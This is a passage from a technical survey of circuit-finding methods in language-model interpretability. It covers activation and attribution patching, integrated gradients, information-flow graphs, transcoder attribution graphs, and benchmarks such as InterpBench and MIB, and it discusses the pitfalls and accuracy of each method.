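With two logits, a base of (0, 0), a donor of (4, 0) and a patched result of (2, 3), R is 8/16 = 0.5. R measures only movement along the direction from the base to the donor, so the unexpected rise of 3 in the second logit doesn't affect it.

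In 31 models, patching the first attention sublayer recovered a large part of the difference, and patching the second recovered almost nothing. In the other 14, the result was reversed. Even the sublayer that recovered more scored below 1, so Mohammadpour and Franke also patched the skip connection, the part of the residual stream that bypasses the sublayer. Patching it alone gave a score of 0.469, and they conclude that the sublayer and the skip connection together account for the entire difference.

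The stream just after the sublayer is the sum of the skip connection and the attention output, so replacing both recreates the donor's vector at that point. If the earlier tokens are the same in both texts, the joint recovery must be 1 whatever the model does with the vector. The substantive claim is that the separate recoveries add up to 1, which would require a recovery of 0.531 from replacing the attention output alone.

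Two conditions would guarantee an exact sum. Neither patch may change the other's value, which holds if the experimenter fixes the attention output while replacing the skip connection. Everything above the patches must also respond linearly, but these models have an MLP and a final normalization there, and neither is linear. Mohammadpour and Franke show elsewhere in the paper that this normalization causes most of the increase in the model's confidence when a second effect agrees with the first. An exact sum therefore has to be established by measurement. The effects can also sum to 1 on average without doing so in any individual model. If one model needs both parts (0 + 0) and either part is enough in another (1 + 1), the average sum is 1.

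In other experiments, the effects of separate patches clearly don't add up to the effect of patching everything together. After layer 16 in *Deneb-Vritra*, patching the markers recovered 0.90 and patching the names recovered 0.56, for a total of 1.46. Patching both along with the descriptions, which recovered nothing by themselves, gave only 1.00, because the marker and name patches partly supply the same information. When Zhang and Nanda repeated Meng and colleagues' experiment in GPT-2 XL, the joint effect was instead larger than the sum. Restoring three, five or ten neighbouring MLPs together produced peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring each one alone. They suggest that the MLPs may do something jointly that none can do alone, or that restoring several together stops corrupted information from passing between them.

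Wang and colleagues found a case where adding separate effects works reasonably well. The heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on two signals about the repeated name, its position and its identity. They patched in every combination of a correct or reversed position with a correct, random or reversed identity, which let them check that the effects add. With 1 for correct, 0 for random and −1 for reversed, the lead was about 2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity, with an average error of 7% of the normal lead.

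### The choice of corruption and measure

Zhang and Nanda tested how much results depend on choices that researchers often treat as details. The first is how to corrupt the prompt. Adding noise to the subject's embeddings produced the clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL that supports Meng and colleagues' account of factual recall. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced the subject with another real one, such as "The Colosseum", the peak nearly disappeared. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. They don't call the noise results illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, replacement gave the sharper peak.

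It also matters which word the researcher changes. In the Mary and John sentences, changing the second "John" revealed at most one of the three heads that copy the answer to the output, while changing the two names in the first clause revealed all three with almost every technique. The results differ because the two changes remove different information and so trace different things through the model. A patching result therefore always depends on the contrast between the original and changed sentences, and a head that is missing from one result may be prominent in another.

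Activation patching can miss a component because of how its effect is measured. Head 11.10 works against the correct name, so restoring it should lower that name's probability. But the corruption had already reduced the probability to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The head's effect was −0.022, too small to meet Zhang and Nanda's detection threshold of about −0.027. The difference between the two names' logits has no such lower limit, and the head was easy to detect with that measure. Zhang and Nanda recommend logit differences for this reason. They also recommend using real replacement words instead of noise wherever a suitable word exists.

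### Compensation by other components

Wang and colleagues removed all three heads that copy the name to the output, expecting the model to fail, but the lead of "Mary" fell by only 5%. The removal had changed the routing it was supposed to reveal. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now copied the name, and one of the heads that had opposed the answer began to support it.

They suspected the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, since training this way favors backup components. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they disabled one attention layer, another compensated, even in models trained without dropout, so dropout may contribute to compensation but isn't required for it. They also found that late MLPs push down the score of the most likely token. If these MLPs push down less once the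 score has fallen, removing a component can appear to have little effect even when the model has no backup for it.

Suppose a head adds 3 to the lead, but when it is removed, other heads add 2.8 more than usual. Its net effect is then only 0.2, while its direct effect, measured with the other heads held at their original outputs, is 3. The net effect predicts what happens to a model without the head, but the direct effect describes the head's part in the original run. Questions about routing are usually about the original run, so a small effect from an ordinary removal is poor evidence that a model wasn't using a route.

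*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting any single layer except the first barely worsened a model's predictions. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, with deeper models holding up better. Removing one layer can therefore reveal little about what normally passes through it. The remaining layers may compensate for the missing one, but these results don't prove that they do, since a layer may matter little for most text.

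One remedy is to remove components in groups. GPT-2 small still did well on the Mary and John sentences when Wang and colleagues disabled any single MLP after the first, but it couldn't do the task at all when they disabled all of those MLPs together. Searching for the right groups takes a lot of computation, however, because the number of possible groups doubles with every component added.

### States that may never occur naturally

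An intervention can also put a model into a state that no real text would produce, and its behaviour there may be a poor guide to how it normally works. Adding noise can have this effect. On clean sentences, the three name-copying heads give "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention. Zhang and Nanda found that with noise in the second "John", these heads divided their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the heads in layers 7 and 8, which normally direct their attention, then recovered only 0.49 of the lead. When the second "John" was replaced with a real name instead, restoring the same heads recovered 1.04. The score was lower with noise because the noise did damage elsewhere, not because the connection was weaker.

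Using real replacement words reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the patched Gaul run, one vector contains the number for France while other columns still contain Gaul, and perhaps no sentence would produce that mixture. Path patching creates even stranger combinations, because it holds most heads at their values from one sentence while another head takes its value from a different sentence. Setting a head's output to zero is cruder still, and Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results. They instead replaced outputs with averages over sentences built from the same template, which preserves the grammar and removes the particular names.

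No intervention can avoid this entirely, because it has to create a situation that didn't occur, but researchers can check whether the parts downstream still behave normally. Zhang and Nanda checked attention after the repair and found that it nearly returned to its usual pattern with real names, but not with noise.

### Patches that open a dormant pathway

Researchers often want to know where a model keeps one piece of information, such as a name's position, within a vector that contains many others. They can patch a single direction and leave the rest of the vector alone. For a direction v of length 1, this means adding the difference between the two runs along v:

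```
patched = original + ((other − original)·v) v
```

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how patching can succeed for the wrong reason. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden values, (x, 0, x). The output is the sum of these values, weighted by 0, 2 and 1. The third value carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second would affect the output but is always 0.

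Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 3, along the direction that combines the first two values equally, (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), changes the hidden values from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3). The output becomes 2×1 + 3 = 5, exactly what an input of 5 produces, even though the third value, which carries the signal, is unchanged. The patch took the difference between the inputs from the disconnected first value and added part of it to the dormant second value.

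Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in the layer 8 MLP of GPT-2 small. This MLP lies between the heads that signal the repeated name's position and the heads that use the signal, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues scored each patch by how much of the correct name's lead it removed, so a score of 100% would leave the two names level. Replacing the MLP's entire hidden activation scored −8%, meaning it slightly increased the correct name's lead. But an optimizer found a single direction within the activation that scored 46.7%. When they removed the part of this direction that the MLP's output matrix ignores, and which therefore can't affect anything, the score dropped to 13.5%. In the same test, the score for a direction in the residual stream fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

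Patching a direction can make a component look like part of a route when it isn't, because the patch can activate a normally dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues argue that almost any MLP between two communicating components is likely to contain a direction with this effect. They use the same mechanism to explain why a small change to one MLP's weights can alter a fact that a model reports, even in a layer where the model doesn't appear to store that fact. Such edits are roughly equivalent to patching one direction, so they too may work through a dormant pathway, and a successful edit doesn't show where the fact was stored.

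Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches, but say the examples moved the field forward. Their first objection has some force even on Makelov and colleagues' own account. In the three-value network, rotating the coordinates makes the supposedly illusory direction the faithful one, so which direction counts as illusory depends on how one describes the hidden layer.

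The objection is harder to defend in GPT-2, because a rotation of this kind would have to mix values from separate components. Researchers can avoid the argument about definitions by also replacing the whole activation and comparing the effects. If replacing the whole activation has no effect but replacing the direction has a large one, either the patch has opened a pathway that the model wasn't using, or the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel each other. Makelov and colleagues consider the second explanation unlikely, because so many MLPs would need to contain such a pair.

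## Estimating many routes at once by attribution

Every activation patch needs its own forward pass (an ordinary run of the model from input to output). In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda calculates that patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes. Attribution methods replace these runs with a calculation that scores every component or route together.

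### A straight-line estimate of every patch

Nanda's method, *attribution patching*, assumes that small changes to an activation change the output in proportion. Let a be the activation's value in the run that receives the patch, a′ its value in the other run, and m the measure of the output, such as the lead of "Paris" over "Lyon". Then

```
m(a′) − m(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · g
```

where g is the gradient, a list of how steeply m rises or falls with each number in a. A backward pass, the procedure that normally computes gradients during training, gives g for every activation in the model. The researcher therefore needs two forward passes to record a and a′ and one backward pass to get g. After that, each estimate takes only subtraction, multiplication and addition. A backward pass costs about as much as two forward passes, so the whole calculation costs about as much as four, and GPT-2 XL needs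 about 30,000 times less computation than with individual patches. Nanda admits that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would patch large pieces first and split up only the ones that mattered.

Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same approximation to connections instead of components. A later sublayer's input is a sum, so replacing one sender's output changes that input only by the change in the sender's term. If this change is (3, −1) and the gradient at the receiver's input is (0.5, 1), the estimated effect of the connection is 3×0.5 − 1×1 = 0.5. The same three passes are enough to score every connection.

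These scores describe a linearised copy of the model that matches its output and slopes on one run but may differ from it everywhere else. Golden's frozen matrices reproduce the output but not the slopes.

### Saturation

The straight line is a poor guide when the output stops responding to an activation that has already had most of its effect. Take an invented model in which m = a/(1 + a). Moving a from 0 to 4 raises m from 0 to 0.8, but the slope is 1 at the start and only 0.04 at the end:

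| Calculation | Estimated change in m |
|---|---|
| Actual patch | 0.80 |
| Slope at a = 0, times 4 | 4.00 |
| Slope at a = 4, times 4 | 0.16 |
| Average of 4 slopes along the way, times 4 | 0.74 |
| Average of 10 slopes along the way, times 4 | 0.79 |

The estimated effect of the same patch is five times too large from one end and five times too small from the other. Syed and colleagues found overestimates in practice. Their estimates fit the effects of real patches weakly (R² = 0.27) and were typically about twice as large. When they gradually changed one outlying connection, the output followed a curve that flattened out, like the one in the example. Underestimates are harder to notice. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that a gradient near zero gives a component a low score however much its activation matters.

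Attention heads can produce an extreme version of this. Suppose a head scores two tokens 5 and 0. The softmax then gives the first token 99.3% of the attention. Lowering its score by 10 would reduce its share to 0.7%, but the slope at the starting point predicts a fall of only about 7 percentage points. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, showed that this saturation makes attribution patching miss important queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its attention scores. They fixed the problem by recomputing the softmax with the patched queries or keys and using the gradient only for the rest of the model.

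In Nanda's tests on the Mary and John sentences, the estimates were accurate for the outputs of individual heads but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP. Patching either of these changes a large share of the vector that normalization rescales, so the method's assumption of a small change fails. Nanda recommends using the method to generate hypotheses and checking the highest scores with real patches. One extra run is enough to catch a false alarm, but a component with a wrongly low score may never be checked.

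### Averaging slopes along a path

*Integrated gradients* reduce the error by averaging the slope at several points between the two values, as in the last two rows of the table. With enough points, the average slope times the distance equals the actual change. The choice of points affects how many are needed. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses the midpoint of each interval, while the original implementation for transformers uses one end. In the invented example, four midpoints give 0.74, and four right-hand endpoints (a = 1, 2, 3 and 4) give 0.46.

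The usual version for connections, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), moves the input embeddings gradually from one prompt to the other and averages the gradient at each receiver. It takes little compute because a few extra passes cover every connection at once. However, everything in the model changes along this path, while a patch changes one connection and leaves the prompt the same. The average may therefore not converge to the patch's effect, even with many steps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that integration reduces saturation errors, but the result still depends on the starting point and the path.

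Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, instead integrated along the patch itself, one head at a time. They compared several methods with real patching on 14 combinations of model and task, and expressed the average error for the five most important components as a percentage of the range of true effects. For plain attribution patching, the error ranged from 7.4% to 68.7%. Ten integration steps reduced it from 18.1% to 3.3% for GPT-2 on the Mary and John task, but only from 68.7% to 63.9% on a factual task for a 410-million-parameter model from the open Pythia family. The second result is strange because, with enough steps, the average must equal the effect of the patch. Either the output changes very irregularly along the path or something other than curvature makes the two measurements differ.

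Zhang and Wang's own correction adds the next term of the approximation, which accounts for how fast the slope is changing. This helps when the change is small. If a goes from 0 to 0.5 in the invented example, m rises by 0.33. The straight line gives 0.5 and the corrected estimate is 0.25, so the error halves. For the change from 0 to 4, the corrected estimate is −12, much worse than the straight-line estimate of 4. The correction also raised the error for the Pythia model on the Mary and John task, from 22.3% to 47.5%. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error to 18.0%.

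They also found that most of the error comes from the nonlinear response of the later network, not from the patched component. The curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04), so researchers can't judge whether an estimate is reliable by examining only the component. Zhang and Wang suggest flagging any component whose correction is large relative to its estimate. This test flags head 4.11 of GPT-2 small, which is part of the indirect-object circuit. The head ranks 7th by real patching but only 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. In the 410-million-parameter model, the test caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but 64% of the components it flagged didn't have errors that large.

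The more accurate estimates also lose much of the speed that motivated the method. Integrating separately for each head with ten steps takes ten backward passes per head, or about 25 days of GPU time per task for a model with 8 billion parameters. Patching a head measures its effect exactly in one forward pass. Integrating head by head is therefore useful for studying the approximation, but not as a replacement for patching.

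### Building a graph from one recorded run

A fast method doesn't need gradients. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, used the fact that every vector in the residual stream is a sum, and scored each term by how close it is to the total. Their method needs neither a backward pass nor a contrasting prompt. For a sum y and one of its terms z,

```
proximity(z, y) = max( |y| − |y − z| , 0 )
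```

where |y| is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in y. A term's importance is its proximity divided by the total proximity of all the terms. The algorithm starts with the last token's final vector, keeps the terms whose importance exceeds a threshold, and repeats the calculation for the vectors those terms came from. The result is a graph that runs from the prediction down to the input tokens. For attention, the algorithm splits each head's output into one term per source token and treats the attention weights as constants.

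The score measures how closely a term resembles the total, regardless of whether the term helps or hurts the answer. In the two-dimensional version of the Paris example, the third sublayer adds (−1, 1) to a running sum of (2, 6), which gives (1, 7), and |y| is 8. The running sum differs from the result by 2, so its proximity is 6. The sublayer's output differs by 8, so its proximity and importance are both 0, although it adds 2 to the lead of "Paris". One step down, the second sublayer gets an importance of 1. Below that, the first sublayer gets 0.75 and the embedding 0.25, even though the first sublayer lowers the lead by 3.

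So the graph describes the original model's own run, with no replacement parts, but importance in it is defined geometrically. The graph also covers everything that helped form the vectors, including heads that do the same thing for almost any text. Patching hides those heads if they work the same way in both prompts. Ferrando and Voita illustrate this with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model has to continue with a number above 32. For contrast, an earlier study had replaced the last two digits of the starting year with 01. Ferrando and Voita found that the model used the same heads for those sentences, presumably because it still has to rule out 00. When they changed the digits to 00, the heads specific to the comparison became less important.

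"Information Flow Routes" reports that its method took 5 seconds on a batch of 50 examples, about 100 times faster than ACDC, an automated search based on patching, which took 8 minutes. Attribution patching also avoids most of that computation, so the method's more distinctive advantage is that it works on any text. In a test on 1,000 ordinary sentences with Llama 2 7B, components contributed in typical patterns for function words such as prepositions, while the patterns for nouns and verbs overlapped much more.

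### Following credit through keys, queries and values

An earlier sublayer can influence an attention head in three ways. It can change the head's *query*, which represents what the current token is looking for, or the *key* of another token, which the head matches against the query. It can also change the *value*, which is the information the head moves. Information Flow Routes follows only the values. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, follow all three with a method called Unpack, and their scores can be negative. It works backwards from the prediction:

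1. Give each component its direct logit attribution for the answer as its initial credit.
2. Divide an attention head's credit among the tokens it attends to, or an MLP's credit among its neurons.
3. Divide each of those shares among the earlier components that helped form the relevant key, query and value, or the neuron's input.
4. Repeat until all the credit has reached the input embeddings.

Each route gets a signed score and a label for every step, such as "through the value". The method needs one forward pass and no gradients or training. Like Information Flow Routes, it describes a run of the original model, but the researchers chose the rules for dividing credit.

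One of these rules, a floor on the divisor, matters a great deal. Suppose two earlier components contribute 5 and −4 to an attention score, for a total of 1. Dividing by the total would give them 500% and −400% of the credit, and repeating this over many layers would produce enormous scores. Chen and colleagues therefore never divide by less than 80% of the sum of the absolute contributions, which is 7.2 here. The shares become 69% and −56%, which are reasonable sizes but add up to only 14% of the credit. In a test on ten prompts, the method gave "Mary" more credit than the second "John" only half the time without a floor, but every time with a floor of 20% or more.

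Results also varied with the other rules. Chen and colleagues tried six variants on 100 Mary and John sentences in GPT-2 small. The variants that followed only keys gave "Mary" the most credit of any token in 1–21% of sentences, while those that followed keys, queries and values did so in 51–97%. Most of the remaining variation came from a special token at the start of the text, which many heads attend to by default. The team then applied the 97% variant to five Pythia models.

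High credit for "Mary" could just reflect copying, since the name is in the sentence and the model outputs it. Chen and colleagues therefore also traced the model's preference for the wrong answer, "John". The sentence contains "John" twice, but the model can only detect the repeat at the second mention. If the method detects the circuit, the first mention should receive much more credit than the second. The table gives credit as a percentage of all positive credit. Its last two columns give the rank correlation, within each layer, between the scores for direct connections and the damage from cutting them.

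| Model size | "Mary" has the most credit | Credit for "John", first mention | Credit for "John", second mention | Correlation, links to attention | Correlation, links to MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 76% | 26.2 | 1.5 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 410M | 100% | 48.8 | −18.1 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 1.4B | 100% | 41.3 | −39.6 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 2.8B | 100% | 35.1 | 3.4 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 6.9B | 100% | 33.9 | −29.3 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

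In control sentences with three different names, the name in the position of the second "John" received credit of 14.7 to 32.5 for promoting itself, so repetition changes the result in every model. The difference doesn't grow steadily with model size and is unusually small in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

The correlations support the scores for direct links, but not necessarily the long routes built from them. Each cut removed one component's contribution from the inputs of all later attention sublayers or all later MLPs. Chen and colleagues tested only five components per layer and chose them to cover the range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to get. They acknowledge that the method describes what the model computed, not how it would respond to a change. They also acknowledge that MLPs and early heads can get high totals just because many routes pass through them.

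### Attribution graphs from a replacement model

Heads and MLPs are large units that each do many unrelated jobs, so researchers at Anthropic wanted to trace routes between smaller, more readable units called features. In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), they built *attribution graphs*, which show how features influence each other and the output on one prompt. They studied a small 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

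They began by training a *cross-layer transcoder*, a second network that imitates all the MLPs. It has up to 10 million features for the small model and 30 million for Haiku. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and adds to the imitated MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. Training rewards accurate imitation and penalizes activity, so only about a hundred features are active for each token. Many features respond to something a person can recognize, such as text about a particular city.

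Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a *replacement model*. The largest version for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. Still, a model that disagrees this often is a weak basis for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues make a *local* replacement model for each prompt:

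1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns, normalization divisors and MLP outputs.
2. Freeze the attention patterns and divisors at their recorded values.
3. At each layer and token, add whatever the transcoder's imitation lacks, so that the total equals the real MLP output.

The output now matches the original exactly, but only because step 3 adds back everything that was missing. These additions appear in the graph as *error nodes*. They influence later nodes but have no inputs of their own, so any route traced back to one ends there.

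With everything else frozen, the only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's threshold. A feature's input is an exact sum of contributions from earlier nodes. Each edge in the graph is one of these contributions, equal to the earlier node's activity multiplied by a fixed weight. Suppose a feature that promotes "Paris" is inactive unless its input exceeds 2. A "France" feature contributes 3, a "capital" feature contributes 1 and an error node contributes 0.2, so the input is 4.2 and the feature is active. Without "France", the input would be 1.2 and the feature would be inactive. The "France" edge is therefore an exact share of the input, 3 out of 4.2, but removing it would reduce the feature's activity by 4.2, from 4.2 to 0.

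A short prompt can still produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values and rescale the edges into each node to add up to 1. If the matrix A contains these shares, A² gives the total strength of all two-step routes, A³ that of all three-step routes, and so on. One matrix calculation gives the whole sum:

```
A + A² + A³ + ... = (I − A)⁻¹ − I
```

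This avoids listing the routes one by one. However, two routes that cancel each other both count as strong. Removing the least influential nodes typically leaves a tenth of the graph and reduces the behaviour it explains by 20%.

The graph for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", shows three main routes. They start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", pass through features that promote each word's first letter, and meet at features that promote "DAG". This account is more readable than any from the earlier methods described here.

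But the graph describes the local replacement model, and its routes between layers can differ from the original model's. A cross-layer feature writes directly to every later layer, whereas a signal in the original may have to pass through a chain of MLPs that each strengthen it. On a prompt about Zagreb, Croatia and Copenhagen, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a route of seven steps, all through features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version merged these features into ones at the first layer. In two graphs made for the same prompt, the average route had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. Ameisen and colleagues consider it an advantage that the shorter graphs are easier to read, but they warn that the merging can hide steps the original performs, which is a serious limitation when the question is which layer relies on which.

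Researchers also tested the graphs by intervening in the original model. One feature's influence on another in a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. When they disturbed the original and replacement models in the same way, the changes one layer later pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. With 10 million features, the researchers could trace about 61% of the influence on the output back to the input tokens, while the rest began at error nodes. On a garbled request for malware, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the model's refusal came from.

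### Explaining why a head attended

As with Golden's matrices, frozen attention patterns don't show why a head attended where it did. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph showed that this "Sally" came from the earlier one, but not why the model attended to it.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap in July 2025. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is the product of a query and a key, which both come from the residual stream by matrix multiplication. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each token:

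```
score = sum over all pairs (i, j) of  q_i · W · k_j
```

Here q_i is a feature's vector at the token that attends, k_j is one at the token it attends to, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. Two features at each token make four pairs. If these contribute 3, 0.5, −0.5 and 2, the score is 5, and the first pair contributes most of it. The full sum also includes bias terms and the part of each token's vector that the features don't reproduce.

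They also wanted to know which heads carried each connection in the graph. The transcoder version couldn't show this because the number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. They therefore trained sparse autoencoders, networks that split a vector into a small number of active features, on the residual stream at every layer. Each edge now spans only one layer, so a researcher can calculate each head's share of it. However, edges through MLPs are no longer linear, and their values come from gradients that may be accurate only near the one prompt. These graphs describe the original model's activations, split into features, and approximate the MLPs between them as locally linear.

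In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that copied the name responded to whether the earlier word was a name and whether it was the name of an aunt or uncle. Removing the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the keys of selected heads made the model predict generic aunts' names instead of "Sally". This required changing 3–10% of the model's heads. When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention patterns of the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough, so the other heads had probably been compensating for the change.

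In another example, Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Haiku didn't seem to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the word in the question, which the researchers had expected it to do.

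The method explains attention scores, but the attention pattern also depends on how tokens compete in the softmax. A token may receive attention because the alternatives had low scores, and researchers have to look for such cases by hand. Error nodes also remain a problem. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed the model attending to the option marked by "correct answer" features, but error nodes hid how information from other tokens had produced those features.

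### Attention features spread over several layers

All these methods require a choice of units, and attention heads may be the wrong ones. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reported evidence that a single attention feature can be spread over several heads, even in different layers. They asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting.

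Researchers trained features to imitate an attention layer in an 18-layer model, and let each feature move information using any mixture of the layer's heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the imitation usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. The restricted features were also harder to interpret, and more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated.

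To look for representations that span layers, Jermyn and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10, first separately and then together. For the same accuracy, the joint autoencoder needed roughly half as many active features as the two separate ones, which they consider significant evidence for such representations. Some of the saving could instead arise because values in both layers come from the same residual stream. Information that stays in the stream from layer 4 to layer 10 appears in both sets of values, and the joint autoencoder can represent it once instead of twice. Jermyn and colleagues chose these two layers because both contain clear induction heads, so the result may not hold for other pairs.

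If features are spread in this way, several heads at different depths might each move part of the same information, so a route doesn't have to run from one identifiable layer to another. A method that scores the heads separately could give each a low score even if the model depends on them together.

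## How inferred routes fare when they are checked

Triangulation relies on the assumption that a route is probably real if several methods point to it. Testing that assumption requires a model whose true routes are already known, and nobody knows them for ordinary language models. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) write in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that they know of no established way to get unique or provably correct circuits for real-world transformers. Researchers have therefore built small models with circuits they chose in advance.

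### Models with a built-in circuit

The simplest approach skips training. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match what a transformer can do. An operation on a single token becomes an MLP, and one that gathers values from several tokens becomes an attention head. The compiler assigns these components to layers and gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream.

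One of their programs computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the text "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. An MLP marks each token with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 if it isn't, and an attention head then averages the marks up to the current position. The compiled model also has an attention sublayer before these two and an MLP after them, but neither does anything, so every route through the model is known.

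Researchers usually evaluate a method on such a model by its *edge AUROC*. An edge is a possible connection between two components, and the method scores each one. The AUROC is the chance that a random edge from the true circuit scores higher than a random edge outside it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if two edges in the circuit score 0.9 and 0.4, and three outside it score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the edge in the circuit scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

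Compiled models turned out to be an easy test. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a perfect score of 1.0 on all four compiled models it tested, although it scored parts of attention heads rather than edges. Most of the weights in these models are zero, unlike in a trained network.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained transformers to follow a given circuit. They assigned each step of a program to a component of the transformer. They then ran the program on one input, but replaced one intermediate value with its value from a second input, and made the same swap in the assigned component. They trained the transformer's output to match the program's, and penalized the transformer if its output changed when they swapped a component with no assigned step. Without this penalty, a transformer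 could pass every test of its assigned components and still compute part of the result in other components.

On 16 of these models, ACDC, the automated search based on patching, beat a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). It wasn't statistically distinguishable from EAP-IG, which scores edges by averaging gradients along a path. Plain edge attribution patching (EAP) did poorly. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to pass every swap, so this ranking may partly reflect how they made the models.

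Tan and colleagues extended the collection in 2026 by training 30 more models and keeping the 8 that passed their checks. They used known circuits from 25 cases to train a neural network that predicts the circuit in a new model. Its median AUROC was 0.946 on 16 cases it hadn't seen. Another method, fitted to each model separately, reached 0.950.

These are good results, but an AUROC of 0.95 is less impressive when true edges are rare. If 20 of 1,000 edges are real, the average real edge still ranks below 49 false ones. Each model also performs only one task, whereas a language model uses the same components for many. Gupta and colleagues describe their benchmark as a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that fails on such simple models won't be reliable on large ones. Success on the benchmark doesn't show that a method will be reliable on large models.

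### Comparing methods on trained models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a common test for models whose true circuits are unknown. Its four tasks are the Mary and John sentences, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The benchmark uses four language models, ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. It also includes a fifth, small model trained to contain a simplified Mary and John circuit, which provides one known answer.

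For the trained models, the score is based on *faithfulness*, which measures how much of the model's behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is replaced:

```
f = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))
```

This applies the recovery score from activation patching to a whole circuit. The term m is the margin of the correct answer over the answer to a contrasting prompt, and the empty circuit is the model with each component's value replaced by its value from that prompt.

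Mueller and colleagues measure f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plot it as a curve. The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under this curve. It can exceed 1 because a circuit can outperform the full model by leaving out components that lower the correct answer's score. The *circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. CMD is the better measure for routing because it also counts these components. The table gives AUROC for the known circuit and CMD for three of the eleven combinations of model and task.

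| Method | Known circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | Mary and John, GPT-2 (CMD) | Mary and John, Qwen 2.5 (CMD) | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Patching every edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, varying the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, varying the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
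| Learned mask over edges | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

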